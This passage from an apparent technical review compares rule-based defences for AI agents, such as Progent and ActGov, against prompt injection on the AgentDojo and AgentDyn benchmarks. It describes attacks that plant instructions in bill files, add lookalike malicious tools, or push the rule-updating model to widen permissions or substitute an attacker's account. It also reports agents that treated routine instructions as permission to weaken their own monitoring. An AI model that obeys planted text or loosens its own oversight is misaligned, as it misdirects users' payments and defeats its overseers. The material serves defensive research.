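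Sixteen of the 288 attempted attacks still succeeded, all because the request did not contain the account number. Nine came from the request to "pay the bill, like last month", three from a request to pay a bill stored in a file, and four from refund tasks in which the recipient's account was in the transaction history.

A model that writes rules from such a request has no good option. A rule allowing payments to anyone would let the agent pay the attacker, and a rule allowing no payments would prevent it from doing its job. The model could wait for the agent to open the bill and then permit the account printed there, but in the AgentDojo attack, the bill is the file in which the attacker has planted instructions.

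A rule not derived from the request can settle some of these cases. In the same four tasks, NOMOS's banking rule, which accepts only payees named by the user or found in the account's history, refused all 37 payments that the agent tried to send to the attacker. It also refused the legitimate payment in the bill-file task, because the payee appeared only in the bill. The NOMOS team points out that an attacker could get into the account's history by sending the user an unsolicited payment, an attack that AgentDojo doesn't include.

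The small model probably explains part of the difference from the original results. In the first version of the paper, updates by four weaker models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B, added little utility and let substantially more attacks succeed. With GPT-4o, Progent's attack success rate on the banking tasks was 2.8%. But a better model would not help when the request does not contain the account number.

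Missing information also limited the generated rules in a test where attackers added a harmful tool to the agent's toolset. Rules generated from the request reduced attack success from 70.3% to 7.3%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A hand-written list of trusted tools reduced the rate to zero because the developer knew which tools belonged there, information that the request did not contain.

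### What a model leaves out

An early measurement from a different kind of agent also points to omissions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule is triggered by a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. People can write such rules by hand or have a model draft them for review.

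Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for embodied agents, which control robots that handle physical objects. The rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, meaning they caught that share of the real dangers. At those rates, for every 1,000 dangers, the rules would miss about 290 and raise about 33 false alarms.

The hand-written rules eliminated all hazardous actions in the ten categories of robot task tested. For self-driving cars, the hand-written rules prevented every traffic violation in the tests, whereas o1's rules did so in five of eight scenarios. A current model might well do better than o1, but a reviewer would still need to look for missing rules as well as wrong ones.

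The effect of an omission depends on what the software does when no rule applies. AgentSpec lets an action run unless a rule catches it, so a forgotten rule lets a dangerous action run. Progent, like Cedar, refuses any action that no rule permits. A forgotten tool is soon noticed because the agent can't use it, but if a rule allows payments and omits a limit on the recipient, a payment to an attacker goes through.

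### Who may loosen a rule

If a system updates its rules during a task, its designers also have to decide who may approve the changes. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. An agent that can approve changes to its own rules could loosen them in the same way, even without an attacker.

Progent uses a separate model call to update the policy, but this call reads tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. In the first version of the paper, Shi and colleagues tried to exploit this by adding a sentence to the planted instructions that reminded the model to update the policy and "permit tools or arguments". In banking, attack success rose from 2.8% to 12.5%.

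The latest version adds a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver compares the rules before and after each update. In effect, it looks for a call *c* such that:

new rules allow *c*, and old rules refuse *c*

If no such call exists, the update can only narrow the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update widens them, and Progent asks for approval.

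In an invented example, the current rule allows payments of up to $100 to Ana or Ben, and the model proposes to allow payments of up to $50 to Ana or Carl. The solver classifies this update as a widening, despite the lower limit, because it would allow a $10 payment to Carl, which the current rule refuses. A change to "up to $50 to Ana" would take effect without a request for approval. AWS's analyser makes a similar comparison when an administrator edits a Cedar policy, but Progent does it while the agent is working.

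Without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes updates. ActPlane provides a similar assurance because an agent can add restrictions but cannot remove inherited ones.

The guarantee covers only changes from one set of rules to the next, so it does not correct a bad first set. If the first rules let the agent pay anyone, a payment to the attacker needs no new permission, and there is no rule change for the solver to flag. A narrower rule can also be wrong. Suppose planted text causes the model to replace "pay anyone" with "pay only ZZ-999", the attacker's account. The new rule permits fewer calls than the old one, so Progent would apply it without asking, and would then block the payment that the user wanted.

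About 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests widened permissions and so needed approval, which is few enough for a person to read each one. But reading a request may not be enough. For example, a user who has told the agent to pay a bill may be asked to permit an unfamiliar account number and have to compare it with the bill.

The experiments give little information about how much the approval step helps. With every widening approved automatically, attack success was 1.0%, so careful approval could remove at most one more percentage point. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the updating model, including one that used a tool to search automatically for effective injections. They again approved every widening, and report only marginal increases in attack success. These results suggest that GPT-4o usually ignored the planted requests for permission. The main argument for the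 solver is its logic, which does not depend on the model continuing to ignore such requests.

The solver also protects only the calls that reach Progent. Users can install Progent as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code, but the agent's built-in tools may then bypass it. Adding Progent to the agent's code covers those tools too.

### ActGov: approval before the agent starts

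*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an administrator the power to change rules and moves most of the work to before deployment. A language model proposes rules based on the tools' specifications, examples of ordinary tasks, and attacks that got past earlier drafts. A solver checks each draft and the model revises it. The administrator reviews the result, and the rules then stay fixed.

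Progent's solver compares new rules with old ones, whereas ActGov's compares them with safety requirements that people have stated separately. To make this possible, ActGov describes every proposed action with a fixed set of facts, each of which has a limited number of possible values. With *r* for a combination of these values and *v* for a verdict, the solver looks for a case in which:

the rules give verdict *v* for *r*, and *v* breaks a safety requirement

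In an invented example, the description has three facts: whether the task permits the tool, whether the action sends data outside the company, and whether the address came from the user, a trusted record or an untrusted source. These facts have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible combinations. A draft rule allows every call to a permitted tool, but the safety requirement forbids sending data to an address from an untrusted source. The solver finds the combination that the rule allows and the requirement forbids, and returns it to the model as a counterexample. When the solver finds no more counterexamples, the draft meets that requirement for all 12 combinations.

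As with AutoCedar's floors and ceilings, the result is only as good as the requirements, and it also depends on each action being described correctly. Code can fill in some facts, such as whether the task permits a tool. A language model has to judge others while the agent is running, including where an argument came from. If planted text makes that model label the attacker's address as the user's, the approved rules will produce the wrong decision.

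Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to find its targets in outside material while ignoring malicious instructions in that material. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of four models they tested as the agent.

| Defence | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn attack success |
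|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

With this model, Progent kept more utility than ActGov on AgentDojo, though ActGov kept more with the other three. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced benign utility by 43 to 55 points across the four models. This is consistent with the "pay the bill" problem, since the model has little to base a rule on when the request leaves the target to be discovered.

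Zhang and colleagues had a stake in ActGov doing well, and their versions of rival systems may not have worked as well as the originals. In their tests, CaMeL completed between 18% and 31% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 77% in Google DeepMind's main reported setting. They also used half of each benchmark's attack cases to develop ActGov's rules, which gave those rules an advantage over the ones Progent generated from each request alone.

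The contribution of the human review is unclear. For the main results, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. In a separate test on AgentDyn without human review, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rules in five rounds from half as much development data. Benign utility was 53.3%, compared with 60.0% in the main test, and attack success was 0.7% in both. The model, the number of rounds and the amount of data also changed, so any of these differences could explain the lower utility.

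When two other models wrote the rules without review, attack success also stayed below 1%, but benign utility was only about 28% and 32%. The choice of model therefore mainly affected how much ordinary work the agent could finish. An administrator who reviews such rules needs to look for legitimate tasks they would block as well as dangerous permissions.

Fixed rules also worked poorly when the tools and tasks changed. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but benign utility was only 10.0%, compared with 60.0% for the rules developed on AgentDyn itself. On AgentDojo, the AgentDyn rules achieved 22.4%, compared with 75.5% for the rules developed there. A company that gives its agent new tools would therefore have to draft, check and approve rules again, and until the administrator had finished, the old rules would block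 most of the new work.
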